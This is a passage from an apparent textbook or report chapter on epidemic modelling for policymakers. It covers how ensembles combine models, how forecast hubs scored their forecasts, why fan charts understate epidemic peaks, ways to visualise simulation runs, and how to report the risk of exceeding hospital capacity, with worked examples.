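Jewell and colleagues advised policymakers to look at several models, because differences between them expose uncertainty that no single interval contains. An ensemble goes further and merges the results into one forecast. The way modellers merge them can change the conclusion. Suppose three models have 95% intervals for R of 0.8 to 1.0, 0.9 to 1.1, and 1.2 to 1.4, each following a bell-shaped curve:

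| Method of combining | Combined 95% interval for R |
|---|---|
| Treat the models as independent measurements of one true value | 1.01 to 1.12 |
| Average the lower limits, and average the upper limits | 0.97 to 1.17 |
| Take the median lower limit and the median upper limit | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Assume that one model is right and each is equally likely to be it | 0.83 to 1.37 |

The top row would lead a minister to conclude that the epidemic was certainly growing, while the bottom row would leave the minister unsure. The top row is hard to justify here because independent measurements of the same number should not disagree this much, and models fitted to the same cases are not independent. The median is useful when one model is badly wrong, but if only one model were right, the median would discard that one too.

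The government published the UK's combined range for R weekly from 29 May 2020 to 1 April 2022. *Chapter 5* accepts that SPI-M-O's equal weights may not be the best choice in future. Equal weights are easy to explain and do not require a committee to rank its own members' work, but they give two nearly identical models twice the weight of one. Zelner and colleagues mention stacking, which gives more weight to models that predict new data well. Stacking is difficult to apply to R because nobody observes its true value. SPI-M-O could check a forecast of hospital admissions within weeks, but it could only compare an estimate of R with later estimates, which also came from models.

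### The record of the forecast hubs

Since 2020, forecast hubs have checked forecasts of cases and deaths on a large scale. A hub collects forecasts from many teams every week in the same format, publishes them with an ensemble, and later scores them.

Coverage alone is a poor score, because an interval from zero to a million deaths would always contain the truth. Hubs therefore use a score that also penalises width. For a 95% interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

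$$\text{score} = (u-l) + 40 \times (\text{distance by which } y \text{ falls outside the interval})$$

and lower is better. If 210 people die, an interval of 100 to 200 scores 100 + 40 × 10 = 500, while an interval of 0 to 400 scores 400. If 150 people die, the narrow interval wins by 100 to 400. The full score averages this calculation over several intervals, such as 50% and 95%, with a different penalty for each, and adds the error of the median.

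The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub received forecasts from more than 90 groups. In the journal PNAS, Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated its forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Of the 27 individual models with a long enough record, about two-thirds were more accurate than a baseline that carried the latest weekly figure forward. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate forecast. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

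A European hub covering 32 countries had similar results. Katharine Sherratt and colleagues reported in eLife that between March 2021 and March 2022 the hub's ensemble scored better than 91% of the individual models' forecasts of deaths and 83% of their forecasts of cases. Using the median of the models' forecasts instead of the mean helped more than weighting the models by past performance.

The US case forecasts were much less dependable during surges, when they mattered most. Velma Lopez and colleagues examined forecasts from 24 teams between August 2020 and December 2021. As cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the share of 95% intervals that contained the reported number of cases fell below 50%. Deaths are easier to forecast a few weeks ahead because they follow cases that have already been reported, whereas future cases depend on infections that have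 not yet happened.

In later influenza seasons, the ensemble was a safe choice but not always the best one. In the CDC's forecasting programme for flu hospital admissions, only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and the ensemble came second. The next season, 12 of 18 models beat the baseline, and the ensemble came fifth. Nobody knew beforehand which models would perform best, so choosing a single model would still have been riskier for a health department than using the ensemble.

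### Reopening a county: 17 models compared

Forecast hubs test predictions of what will happen. Katriona Shea and colleagues used several models to compare policies, in a study published in PNAS in 2023. Early in the pandemic, they asked modelling teams to project six months of COVID-19 in a typical mid-sized American county of about 100,000 people under four strategies:

- keeping non-essential workplaces closed throughout;
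- reopening them when cases had fallen to 5% of their peak;
- reopening them two weeks after the peak;
- reopening them immediately.

The teams first made their projections separately, which stopped early or prominent teams from influencing the others. They then met to discuss the results, which helped them find where they had understood the question differently, and submitted revised projections. The discussion removed disagreement caused by these different interpretations while leaving real scientific disagreement in the results. This procedure is a form of structured elicitation, which researchers developed for collecting expert judgements.

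The 17 models' projections of how many people would be infected varied widely, but their rankings of the strategies were very similar. In the combined results, up to half the population could be infected if workplaces reopened fully, and keeping them closed reduced the median number of infections by 82%. The combined projections were consistent with what later happened in counties of similar size.

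The models' agreement on ranking is not very informative, because the four strategies ran from strict to lenient and nearly any model of transmission would predict fewer infections with longer closures. A more informative result was that neither intermediate strategy offered most of the health benefit for a much shorter closure. A county government had to weigh infections against weeks of lost work, so it needed to know how many infections each strategy would prevent, and the models disagreed on this.

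### When all the models are wrong together

Averaging models cancels errors only if the models make different ones. If each of n models has errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ (rho), the variance of the average's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the models' errors are uncorrelated, averaging ten models reduces the typical error by 68%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models reduces it by 26%, and no number of additional models could reduce it by more than 29%. SPI-M-O's models used much the same British data, and their builders sat on the same committee, so their errors may have been correlated.

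Shared errors seem to be common when an epidemic changes direction. The American teams used many different methods, yet most missed the start of the same waves. Many teams also erred together in the British projections for July 2021 and the Scenario Modeling Hub's projections of the Delta wave. *Chapter 5* describes SPI-M-O's combined projections as especially volatile when a wave was turning and unable to predict the timing or height of a peak.

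When models agree, the result is less likely to reflect one team's mistake, but every team may have made the same wrong assumption. An official who sees only the combined interval cannot tell how many assumptions the teams shared. A committee can help by listing the shared assumptions next to the interval. It can also seek out a team with different data or methods, which will usually add more information than another version of a model it already has.

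An ensemble is still preferable to a single model, which would probably share the common errors and add its own. Ensembles have outperformed most of their member models even in difficult periods. But their intervals are likely to be least reliable just as a wave begins, so planners may want to hold more beds in reserve then than the upper limit suggests.

### Which uncertainties the models leave out

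Thorén and Gerlee argue that models "domesticate" uncertainty, a metaphor they take from earlier research on climate policy. A real epidemic involves more unknowns than anyone can handle, so a modeller selects some, represents them with parameters and distributions, and leaves out the rest. The resulting interval quantifies only the selected uncertainties. For example, a modeller might include uncertainty about R but not about what happens to patient care after hospitals have been full for two months, even though the second may worry a health minister more.

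They accept that no model could work without this selection, but they object that the reasons for it often have little to do with what the policymaker needs to know. Modellers often omit something because it lies outside their expertise, does not fit their software, or is so uncertain that including it would make the results useless.

Including more factors in a model does not remove uncertainty about the model itself. In early April 2020, researchers published a model that simulated individuals in Sweden, using facts and assumptions about households, travel, workplaces, schools, compliance with rules and intensive-care admissions. It projected 90,000 deaths by 1 June if the country kept its existing measures. Thorén and Gerlee put the actual number at about 6,000. They suggest that the researchers had to make assumptions in at least eight fields, more than any one group could judge well,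 and that each addition brought in more uncertainty.

This can only be part of the explanation, and they present it as one possibility among several. Uncertain parameters alone should give a projection a very wide interval, not make it fifteen times too high. Some of the assumptions must also have been wrong in the same direction. The example shows that detail can make a model look more realistic without making it more accurate, which is a risk for any official choosing between a simple model and an elaborate one.

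Models of school closures show how an omission can affect a decision. *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy* (Silva, Del Valle and Plank, 2025) points out that these models usually report infections, admissions and deaths but leave out lost education, mental health and the burden on parents. Modellers often compare only open schools with closed ones, without testing the option of keeping schools open while closing bars and restaurants. They may also leave out children spending more time with their grandparents, which could increase infections among the people most at risk. Adding more models with the same omissions would make the estimate of infections more reliable but would not help a minister weigh infections against the harm to children.

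Thorén and Gerlee want modellers and policymakers to design models together, so that the uncertainties in the model match the policymaker's responsibilities. They add that openness about uncertainty may then matter less, because the policymaker can use the result without knowing how the model works. That seems too optimistic, because a minister cannot know that a model suits a decision unless someone explains what it leaves out, and the decision may change within weeks. IHME built its model to help hospitals prepare for a surge, which required a forecast of a few weeks, but the White House soon used it to decide how long the country should maintain social distancing.

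## Drawing many simulated epidemics on one graph

An uncertainty analysis can produce a hundred to several thousand runs, which policymakers usually see as one graph. This is often a fan chart, with a central line and shaded bands showing the intervals at each date. *Striking a Balance* (2024), a study of forecast graphics, cites an estimate that about 60% of COVID-19 visualizations relied on confidence intervals. Fan charts are compact and familiar, but they can make the peak of an epidemic look much lower than it is in any of the runs.

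### How a fan chart can miss the peak

The median and intervals in a fan chart come from ranking the runs separately on each date, so a run near the top in March may be near the bottom in May. The median line therefore joins values from different runs and may not resemble any epidemic the model simulated.

Summarizing the runs separately for each date is the right method for a question about a particular date, such as how many beds hospitals will need on 15 January. It can give a badly wrong answer about the worst week, whenever that comes. Suppose five runs each need 1,000 beds in one week and 200 in the other four, and each run peaks in a different week. Every week, four runs need 200 beds and one needs 1,000, so the median line is flat at 200 and the mean line is flat at 360. A manager who prepared 360 beds would run out in the peak week of all five runs.

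A 95% band would at least reach about 1,000, but not if fifty runs peaked in fifty different weeks. Only 2% of the runs would then be at their peak in any one week, and the band leaves out the top 2.5%.

| Beds needed | Five runs, five weeks | Fifty runs, fifty weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point of the median line | 200 | 200 |
| Highest point of the mean line | 360 | 216 |
| Highest point of the 95% band | About 1,000 | 200 |
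| Peak in every run | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, showed that summarising runs date by date systematically suppresses this kind of information. The reason fits in one line of mathematics. Write q(t) for some percentile of the runs on date t, and Q for the same percentile of the runs' peaks. Then

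$$\max_t\, q(t) \le Q$$

On any date, each run is at or below its own peak, so a percentile of that day's values cannot be higher than the same percentile of the peaks. The median line and both edges of the band in a fan chart can therefore be too low as summaries of the peaks, but not too high, and the same is true of the mean. They are close to the correct values only if the runs peak at about the same time.

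Modellers can check for this by counting the runs that peak above the highest point of the 75th-percentile line. If the line summarised the peaks correctly, about a quarter of the runs would peak above it, but in the five-run example all five do.

Adding up weekly summaries can give a total that is too low or too high. In the five-run example, every run uses 1,800 bed-weeks, but the weekly medians add up to 1,000 and the top edge of the band adds up to about 5,000. Only the weekly means add up to the right total. A planner who needs the total demand over a winter should therefore ask for an interval calculated from the runs' totals.

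The size of the error depends on how far apart the peaks are. If each run is a bell-shaped wave with a standard deviation of three weeks, the highest point of the mean line is 5% too low when the peak dates have a standard deviation of one week, 29% too low when it is three weeks, and 55% too low when it is six. A fan chart is therefore usually adequate for a forecast of the next few weeks, but much less so for a scenario that covers a whole winter.

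McCabe and colleagues found that the timing of peaks was most likely to vary between runs in models where immunity strongly affects transmission or where restrictions start at a threshold number of infections. Chance adds to this variation. At a growth rate of 0.1 a day, a run that happens to start with twice as many infections as another will stay about a week ahead of it, and may trigger restrictions a week earlier.

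### Drawing individual runs

If the modeller draws every run as a thin line, readers can see the peaks, any second waves and how long each wave lasts. But *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) points out that they have to judge by eye which outcomes are most likely. Readers can, by contrast, mistake a summary display for a definite prediction.

Separate lines have more experimental support than the other alternatives to a fan chart. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that people shown bands were more likely to assume a bell-shaped distribution and tended to perceive a narrower range of outcomes. In *Striking a Balance*, members of the US public predicted deaths most accurately from a small selection of lines. But the lines in both studies came from different models rather than repeated runs of one model. The studies used climate projections and four-week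 forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, so neither tested whether lines help with epidemic peaks that are months apart.

A hundred lines on one graph are hard to tell apart, and *Striking a Balance* repeats earlier advice to show six to nine. The modeller then has to choose which ones. Nine runs picked at random will include none of the most severe 5% about 63% of the time, and those are the epidemics a hospital planner most needs to see.

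Zou and colleagues instead chose the forecasts closest to nine evenly spaced percentiles, from the lowest to the highest. This always includes the extremes but exaggerates how common they are. With 100 runs, the highest and lowest would make up two of the nine lines. *Striking a Balance* sorted forecasts into eight clusters by their final value and drew one from each, so a cluster of one forecast got as many lines as a cluster of twenty. Readers of either graph would be wrong to treat the share of lines above a threshold as a probability.

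Counting lines works better if each line represents the same number of runs. McCabe and colleagues describe a COVID-19 study that ranked its runs by total cases and drew one from each tenth of the ranking. If three of the ten lines have totals above some level, roughly 30% of the runs do. Counting is less reliable for peaks, because two epidemics with the same total can have very different peaks. A modeller who expects questions about beds should rank the runs by peak demand.

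Another team kept all its runs on the graph and drew those near the median in darker colours. This reduces clutter but makes the severe runs harder to see. When Zou and colleagues drew some lines faintly, readers perceived a narrower range. Animation avoids clutter by showing one run at a time, and *Striking a Balance* cites studies in which it improved the public's judgements about distributions. But an animation is little use in a printed briefing, and a viewer who stops watching early may miss the rare severe runs.

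### Curve boxplots

Juul and colleagues proposed ranking whole runs instead of the values on each date. The modeller picks a few runs at random, marks the highest and lowest values among them on each date, and checks which runs stay between those limits. After many repetitions, the runs that stayed within the limits most often are ranked as the most central. A curve boxplot shades the area covered by the most central half of the runs, and the modeller can use the most central run as the middle line.

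The shaded area always reaches the highest peak among the runs it covers. In the five-run example, it would reach 1,000 beds whichever three runs it included. It would reach that height in three different weeks, so a reader could think that demand would be high for three weeks, when each run has only one week of high demand. The area also contains at least half the runs on every date, and usually more, so it is not a 50% interval for each date.

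A run can also rank as extreme because it peaks unusually early or late, even if its peak is an ordinary size, so the runs outside the shaded area are not necessarily the most severe. McCabe and colleagues think that curve boxplots, the darker lines and the runs chosen by tenths can all be hard for non-technical readers to interpret. This is their professional judgement, and they did not test it on readers.

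### An intensive-care example

McCabe and colleagues recommend instead drawing all the runs and plotting the numbers that matter for the decision separately. They demonstrated this with their projections of intensive-care demand, which had 100 runs for each of two hypothetical policies. Restrictions began on fixed dates under the "scheduled" policy, while under the "reactive" policy they began when the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care reached a set level.

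The two policies had very similar median lines on an ordinary fan chart, and similar central estimates for the size and date of the peak, so a minister who looked only at these would have seen little reason to prefer either policy. But the individual runs peaked at about the same time and at different heights under the scheduled policy, while both the height and the date varied widely under the reactive policy. This is at least partly because a fixed date applies to every run, whereas different runs reach the trigger level on different days.

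The team coloured each run by the rank of its first peak, from green for the highest to purple for the lowest. Beside the runs, a second plot showed the date and size of each first peak as a dot in the same colour as its run, so a reader could find a high dot and then look for the matching line. The colours are less informative about later waves, because a run with a small first peak may have a large second one. They also show rank rather than size, so neighbouring colours may represent almost equal peaks or very different ones.

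The team then added a line at 1,500 beds, the assumed intensive-care capacity:

| | Scheduled restrictions | Reactive restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Median demand over time | Very similar to reactive | Very similar to scheduled |
| Date of the first peak | Varies little | Varies widely |
| Runs that exceed 1,500 beds | 50% | 70% |
| First day above capacity | Varies less | Varies more |
| Time spent above capacity | Longer | Shorter |

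With scheduled restrictions, officials mainly have to decide how many extra beds to provide. With reactive restrictions, they may also need to get the beds quickly, because the surge could come at very different times. The comparison does not show which policy is better, because hospitals exceed capacity more often under reactive restrictions but for less time. Reactive restrictions might suit a hospital system that can cope with a week of overcrowding but not a month.

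The percentages are less precise than they look. With only 100 independent runs for each policy, a gap of 20 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 7 to 33 points from sampling alone. More runs would narrow that interval with little extra computation. The percentages could also change considerably if the bed capacity were slightly different. Half the scheduled runs exceeded 1,500 beds, so their median peak was close to that number.

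McCabe and colleagues put a short written message on each plot and argue that the set of plots is clear and shows uncertainty openly. They did not measure whether policymakers understood it better than a fan chart. They argue convincingly that the plots contain information missing from the fan chart, but a minister with two minutes to spare might not find it among 100 coloured lines and might do better with the dots alone.

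Separate boxplots of peak size and peak date are simpler still. *How Local Interactions Impact the Dynamics of an Epidemic* used them to summarise 100 runs at a time and presented them as giving a fuller picture than a mean and standard deviation. Unlike a plot with a dot for each run, separate boxplots do not show whether early peaks also tend to be large, which could leave hospitals with the most patients and the least time to prepare.

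### Keeping the runs

Modellers can draw these graphs only if they still have the runs. When several teams combine their results, each usually submits only a set of percentiles for every week. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) compared this practice with collecting whole runs. In July 2022, five teams sent the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub up to 100 runs each for every scenario and outcome they modelled in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain.

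The hub could use the 5,920 runs to estimate the number, size and dates of peaks, and to calculate that 10% of the runs had a higher total than the previous year. It could not have meaningfully estimated any of this from the weekly percentiles.

The upper limits also depended on how the hub combined the models. For cases in Spain, the top of the 98% interval averaged 1,016 a week per 100,000 people when the hub pooled all the runs, but 173 when it took the median of three models' percentiles. The central estimates hardly differed. Pooling percentiles in a way that preserved disagreement between the models gave almost the same band as pooling the runs, so the low figure came from taking the median. Even a correctly pooled band cannot show the peaks of individual runs.

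Percentiles need less storage than runs, allow teams whose models do not produce runs to take part, and are usually enough for a short-term forecast. But storage is a weak reason to discard the runs behind a long-range scenario, because a hub that already stores 23 percentiles a week would need only about four times as many numbers to store 100 runs.

### Interactive charts

An interactive chart lets a reader choose a scenario, highlight one run or change the assumed number of beds. This is useful to an analyst who has time to explore and a question the modeller did not foresee. McCabe and colleagues warn that more options can overwhelm people. In government, two officials may also use different settings and believe they are discussing the same projection. Opening the chart on the same view each time and printing the chosen assumptions on every saved image would reduce that risk.

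*Visualization for epidemiological modelling* (Dykes, Abdul-Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes how more than 20 visualization specialists volunteered to help Scottish COVID-19 modellers. One animation of a simulated transmission network showed it breaking into many unconnected outbreaks, so the modellers lowered the model's rate of random infection. This is good evidence that such graphics can help modellers find problems in their own work, but it doesn't show that ministers benefit. The volunteers also acknowledge that their conclusions come from shared reflection rather than a planned study.

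*Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues, 2024) also recommends interactive features. Its experiments compared ways of drawing an interval, such as bands, blur and circles, so they support this recommendation only indirectly. In one experiment, people from health authorities, medicine and neuroscience reported in about a third of tasks that they lacked information they needed. They wanted to know how the interval related to likelihood, or which model and parameters produced it. An interactive chart could provide these details on request, but two lines of text under a printed chart could also provide them.

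### Whether to draw a central line

A central line gives readers one epidemic to remember, which is useful if the runs are similar but misleading if they differ. In the five-run example, the median line has no peak. *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean* (Tomo, Tamano and Yoneoka, 2026) shows that averaging can also create peaks. Each simulated epidemic in the paper had a single wave, but the date-by-date mean and median had several low ones.

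Their solution is to shift the curves in time so that the peaks come closer together, then find a single curve as near as possible to all of them. This curve must also satisfy the model's equation for how people become infectious and recover. They applied the method to six sets of parameters from early COVID-19 studies, which produced peaks from about day 50 to after day 500. The resulting curve had one peak, at around day 130.

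This average curve looks like a real epidemic, but it doesn't show that the studies' predicted peaks differed by more than a year. It also depends on the type of average used. A median-like average implied an R0 of 3.25, while a mean-like average implied 2.06. A modeller who draws such a curve should show the range of peak dates beside it.

A modeller can also draw one actual run, such as the most central run in a curve boxplot, and label it as an example. Another choice is to leave out the central line, although national modelling teams have disagreed about whether policymakers need one. If some simulated epidemics die out and others grow large, one line for each group is more accurate than a single line between them.

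### Axes and counts

The range of the vertical axis affects how large an epidemic looks. In the earlier example of uncertain growth rates, the median projection for day 40 was 546 infections and the top of the interval was 4,034. On an axis that runs to 4,500, the median is 12% of the way up and current infections are barely visible. On an axis that stops at 1,000, the median is more than halfway up, but most of the interval is missing. If the modeller has to cut off the interval, a label can give its upper limit. Graphs that compare policies should use the same axis, or a small epidemic may look as large as a severe one.

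Equal distances represent equal differences on a linear axis and equal ratios on a logarithmic axis, so an epidemic with a constant growth rate appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. This makes a change in growth easy to see, which helps an epidemiologist judge whether a restriction is working. A logarithmic axis is less suitable for questions about capacity. If it runs from 10 to 10,000, demand for 2,000 beds is only a tenth of the graph's height above demand for 1,000.

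A logarithmic axis also changes how the uncertainty looks. An interval from 250 to 4,000 beds around an estimate of 1,000 appears symmetrical, because the limits are one quarter and four times the estimate. A planner deciding how many beds to add needs a linear axis, which shows that the upper limit is 3,000 beds above the estimate and the lower limit only 750 below it.

Cumulative counts can make an uncertain forecast look precise. Suppose 10,000 people have died and the interval for next week's deaths is 200 to 800. That interval extends 60% above and below its midpoint, but the interval for the cumulative total, 10,200 to 10,800, extends only about 3%. The cumulative line also keeps rising when weekly deaths fall. *Outbreak analytics* advises against using cumulative counts to graph an epidemic's course because they obscure what is happening now, and adds that models fitted to them tend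 to understate uncertainty because each day's total includes the counts from all earlier days.

Cumulative counts are still the right choice for a question about totals, such as how many courses of a drug to buy for the winter. Differences in timing don't affect them once the wave is over. All five runs in the bed example end at 1,800 bed-weeks, whichever week they peaked in. A hospital manager would still need the graph showing that every run reaches 1,000 beds.

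## Reporting the risk of crossing a policy threshold

A hospital manager who knows that every run reaches 1,000 beds still has to compare that number with the beds available. Many policy questions involve a threshold like this, such as the number of intensive-care beds or the number of vaccinations a government has promised, and policymakers tend to like seeing it on a graph. Once they specify the threshold, a modeller can use the runs to estimate how likely the epidemic is to cross it, by how much, when, and for how long.

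### Chance, size, date and duration

To estimate the chance of exceeding capacity, the modeller counts the runs in which demand exceeds capacity on at least one day and divides by the total number of runs. The 50% and 70% figures in the intensive-care example came from this kind of calculation.

The chance of exceeding capacity at some point can be much higher than the chance on any one date. In the earlier example of five runs that peak in different weeks, hospitals with 500 beds have a 20% chance of running short in each of those weeks but a 100% chance over the whole period. *Analytic solution of Markovian epidemics without re-infections on heterogeneous networks* (2023) defines the probability of exceeding hospital capacity as the highest single-date probability, which would be 20% here. A minister who wants to keep hospitals from overflowing at any point in the winter needs the probability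 for the whole period.

*The decision uncertainty toolkit* (Wiggins, Varughese and colleagues, 2025) provides measures, graphs and software for reporting the risk of crossing a threshold. *Time-outcome fan plots*, a guide to the software, DUToolkit, gives an example of an epidemic with no intervention and a capacity of 750 hospital beds. Demand exceeds capacity in 95% of the simulation runs. On average, it first exceeds capacity on 23 January, about three weeks after the start, and stays above it for 25 days. Runs that never exceed capacity have no crossing date, so the average date is meaningful only alongside the share of runs that cross. The software measures only the first period above capacity, which could mislead officials who expect a second wave.

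The date of crossing matters because restrictions take time to work. In *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation*, a study of Chicago, acting seven days later raised the probability of exceeding intensive-care capacity by 10–60%, and stronger measures could not make up for the delay. The warning can also come late, as it did in Austria, where forecasters compared their projections with a threshold of 33% of intensive-care beds. According to *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system*, their forecast for the week to 25 October 2020 was far too low, and their next one showed the number of patients crossing the threshold in two to three weeks.

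### The expected-risk formula

Suppose hospitals have 100 beds, and four equally likely runs project demand on a single day under two policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Beds needed in the four runs | 90, 95, 105, 110 | 60, 70, 80, 180 |
| Mean | 100 | 97.5 |
| Chance of exceeding capacity | 50% | 25% |
| Average excess in the runs that exceed it | 7.5 beds | 80 beds |
| Expected excess over all runs | 3.75 beds | 20 beds |

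Policy B has the lower mean and the lower chance of an excess, but its expected excess is more than five times as large. The expected excess counts every run below capacity as zero, so spare beds in one run do not cancel a shortage in another. It equals the chance of an excess multiplied by the average excess when there is one. An official may find it more useful to see these two numbers separately, because a one-in-four chance of being 80 beds short calls for different preparations than a guaranteed shortage of 20.

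The toolkit's measure, expected risk, adds up the excess over all the days in each run and then averages across runs:

$$\text{Expected risk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\sum_{t}\big(\max(D_t,\,O_{nt}) - D_t\big)$$

N is the number of runs, O is the demand in run n on day t, and D is the capacity on that day. If the policy sets a minimum, such as a number of vaccinations, the term in brackets becomes the shortfall, D − min(D, O). *Calculating Risk*, another of the software guides, adds a version that gives some runs more weight than others. The weights must average 1 rather than add up to 1, because the formula still divides by N.

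The result has a natural unit, patient-days above capacity. Ten patients too many for three days, for example, make 30 patient-days. Wiggins and colleagues nevertheless call the result abstract and recommend reporting it as a percentage change from a baseline. In *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies*, Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues (2021) had already calculated the same sum for each run of a Dutch model, calling it "IC patient-days in excess", and the toolkit's "novel" measure is the average of that sum across runs.

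### School closure or masking

Wiggins and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on an invented choice between closing schools and requiring masks, with 1,727 runs over 200 days and a capacity of 750 hospital beds. They altered the runs from earlier work, so the results are not evidence about either policy.

| | School closure | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean peak demand (95% interval) | 767 (333 to 1,533) | 781 (313 to 1,452) |
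| Chance of exceeding capacity | 49% | 53% |
| Mean total patient-days in hospital | 48,393 | 39,809 |
| Excess at the peak in the worst 2.5% of runs | At least 783 beds | At least 702 beds |
| Expected risk, in patient-days above capacity | 3,862 | 3,267 |
| Change from doing nothing | −91.5% | −92.8% |

School closure gives a lower mean peak and a lower chance of exceeding capacity, but masking does better on every other measure because demand falls faster after the peak with masking. Dividing the expected risk by the chance of exceeding capacity gives the average excess in the runs that exceed it, which is about 7,900 patient-days with school closure and 6,200 with masking. Which policy is less likely to exceed capacity also depends on the threshold. At 1,452 beds, the chance is 2.5% with masking and slightly higher with school closure, so the order reverses somewhere between 750 and 1,452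 beds.

The percentages make the policies look almost the same because both are so much better than doing nothing, but masking has an expected risk 15% lower than school closure. The toolkit's standard wording for decision-makers can also mislead. It describes the percentage as a reduction in "the expected risk of exceeding the policy target", which an official could easily take to mean that the target is now unlikely to be exceeded. With school closure the reduction is 91.5%, yet hospitals still run out of beds in about half of the runs.

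The article also gives the mean excess at the peak as 17 beds for school closure and 31 for masking. These figures are the mean peaks minus 750, so runs below capacity offset runs above it, which the expected-risk formula was designed to prevent. Without that offsetting, the average for school closure must be higher than 17, since the worst 2.5% of runs alone contribute almost 20 beds to it. In DUToolkit's *Probability density plots with risk shading*, which uses a different sample of runs for school closure, the average calculated run by run is 157 beds.

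### The four displays

Each of the toolkit's displays marks capacity with a dashed line:

- a fan chart of demand over time, with the mean and the 50% and 95% bands;
- a curve showing the distribution of the runs' peaks, shaded where they exceed capacity, so that the shaded area is the chance of an excess;
- a "raincloud" plot, which puts these curves for all the policies on one graph with a box plot beside each;
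- a stack of curves showing demand at the peak and at ten-day steps up to 30 days before and after it.

According to the standard description of the fan chart, more shading above the threshold line means more risk. This does not hold when the runs peak at different times. In the earlier example of fifty runs, a line at 500 beds would have no shading above it, although every run exceeds capacity at some point.

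The other displays avoid this problem by using each run's own peak. In the example, the stacked curves show that demand is clearly lower with masking at 20 and 30 days from the peak. But they line up the peaks of all the runs, which removes the dates. Wiggins and colleagues concede that the raincloud plot may not suit distributions with very long tails. This limitation matters because a policy with a small chance of disaster has that kind of distribution.

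### Choosing the threshold in Austin, Texas

Austin used a threshold of this kind to run its COVID-19 restrictions from May 2020. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, describe how they chose the numbers of daily hospital admissions at which the city would tighten or relax its rules. They looked for the triggers that kept restrictions as short and mild as possible while intensive-care demand stayed within capacity in at least 95% of runs. They then compared that design with four others, using 300 new runs for each and a capacity of 331 beds:

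| Rule for changing restrictions | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity | 95th percentile of patient-days above capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended design, four stages | 14 | 2.7% | 0 |
| Same aim, two stages | 65 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Four stages, designed around all hospital beds | 0 | 20% | 1,476 |
| Thresholds based on France's | 39 | 38% | 1,273 |
| Thresholds proposed at Harvard | 42 | 0% | 0 |

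An excess was almost twice as likely under the French thresholds as under the design based on all hospital beds, but the 95th percentile was lower. The 99th percentile was higher under the French thresholds, at 2,948 patient-days against 2,388, though with 300 runs it depends on only about three of them. The median was zero for all five rules, so the city could not have used it to compare them. Small differences in the estimated chances are also weak evidence, since 2.7% is 8 runs and 1.7% is 5. If the true chance of an excess were 1%, about one set of 300 runs in twenty would contain none.

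Showing the days of lockdown next to the risk let officials see how many more days a lower risk would require. They still had to decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID-19 patients from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other conditions and too few staff. The recommended policy had a 2.7% chance of exceeding the old capacity, but its median peak was 255 patients, so it exceeded the new capacity in more than half of the model runs. Yang and colleagues recalculated and advised earlier triggers. The city moved to its strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January. One winter is not enough to confirm the estimated probabilities, but the old capacity figure would clearly have led officials to underestimate the risk.

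Expected risk also depends on the threshold. *The Decision Uncertainty Toolkit*, a 2023 set of slides by Wiggins, Rafferty and colleagues, uses an earlier version of the school-closure example, with a capacity of 700 beds and an expected risk of 4,777. The later figure, for 750 beds, is 3,862, about a fifth lower, probably mostly because the threshold changed. The toolkit lets capacity vary by date but treats it as known. If hospitals are unsure how many beds they can staff, the modeller can repeat the calculation for several capacities or draw a different capacity for each run.

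### One large excess or many small ones

The formula gives the same score to one patient too many for 100 days and 100 patients too many for one day. It also gives a definite excess of 10 patients the same score as an even chance of 0 or 20. Wiggins and colleagues state both assumptions. They are reasonable if every extra patient adds about the same burden, for example when another region will take them all, but not if staff can cope with ten extra patients and would be overwhelmed by a hundred.

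Evidence on how harm increases as hospitals fill up is mixed. *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the United States would have 12,000 excess deaths in the two weeks after intensive-care occupancy reached 75%, and 80,000 after it passed 100%. This suggests that harm grows faster than occupancy. But the estimates included deaths from COVID-19 itself, which are numerous whenever hospitals are full, and the study used a type of regression that normally assumes an exponential curve.

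Wilde, Mellan and colleagues (2021), in *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk*, followed 7,133 intensive-care patients in England and found that the risk of death rose roughly linearly with occupancy, with no particular level at which the increase began. Compared with patients admitted when 45–85% of ventilator beds were full, the odds of dying were 23% higher for those admitted when more than 85% were full and 17% lower for those admitted when less than 45% were full. This study is better evidence about the care of individual patients because it adjusted for age and illness, though it omits people who never reached intensive care.

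In both studies, deaths rose well before hospitals ran out of beds. A policy that kept hospitals 99% full for three months would have an expected risk of zero, the same as a policy that kept them half empty.

A second threshold partly solves both problems. If hospitals in the one-day example could open 30 emergency beds, the expected excess over 130 beds would be zero for policy A and 12.5 for policy B, which makes the danger in B much clearer. A lower threshold, such as 85% occupancy, would show strain before hospitals reach capacity. Wiggins and colleagues suggest reporting several thresholds in one table. Another option is to convert the excess into deaths, as *Construction of a demand and capacity model for intensive care* did for England in the winter of 2020–21. Lack of beds caused no extra deaths in its optimistic scenario and between 49,178 and 103,735 in its pessimistic one. Ministers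 would immediately understand a figure in deaths, but the modeller has to assume how many patients die without a bed.

### Errors carried over from the runs

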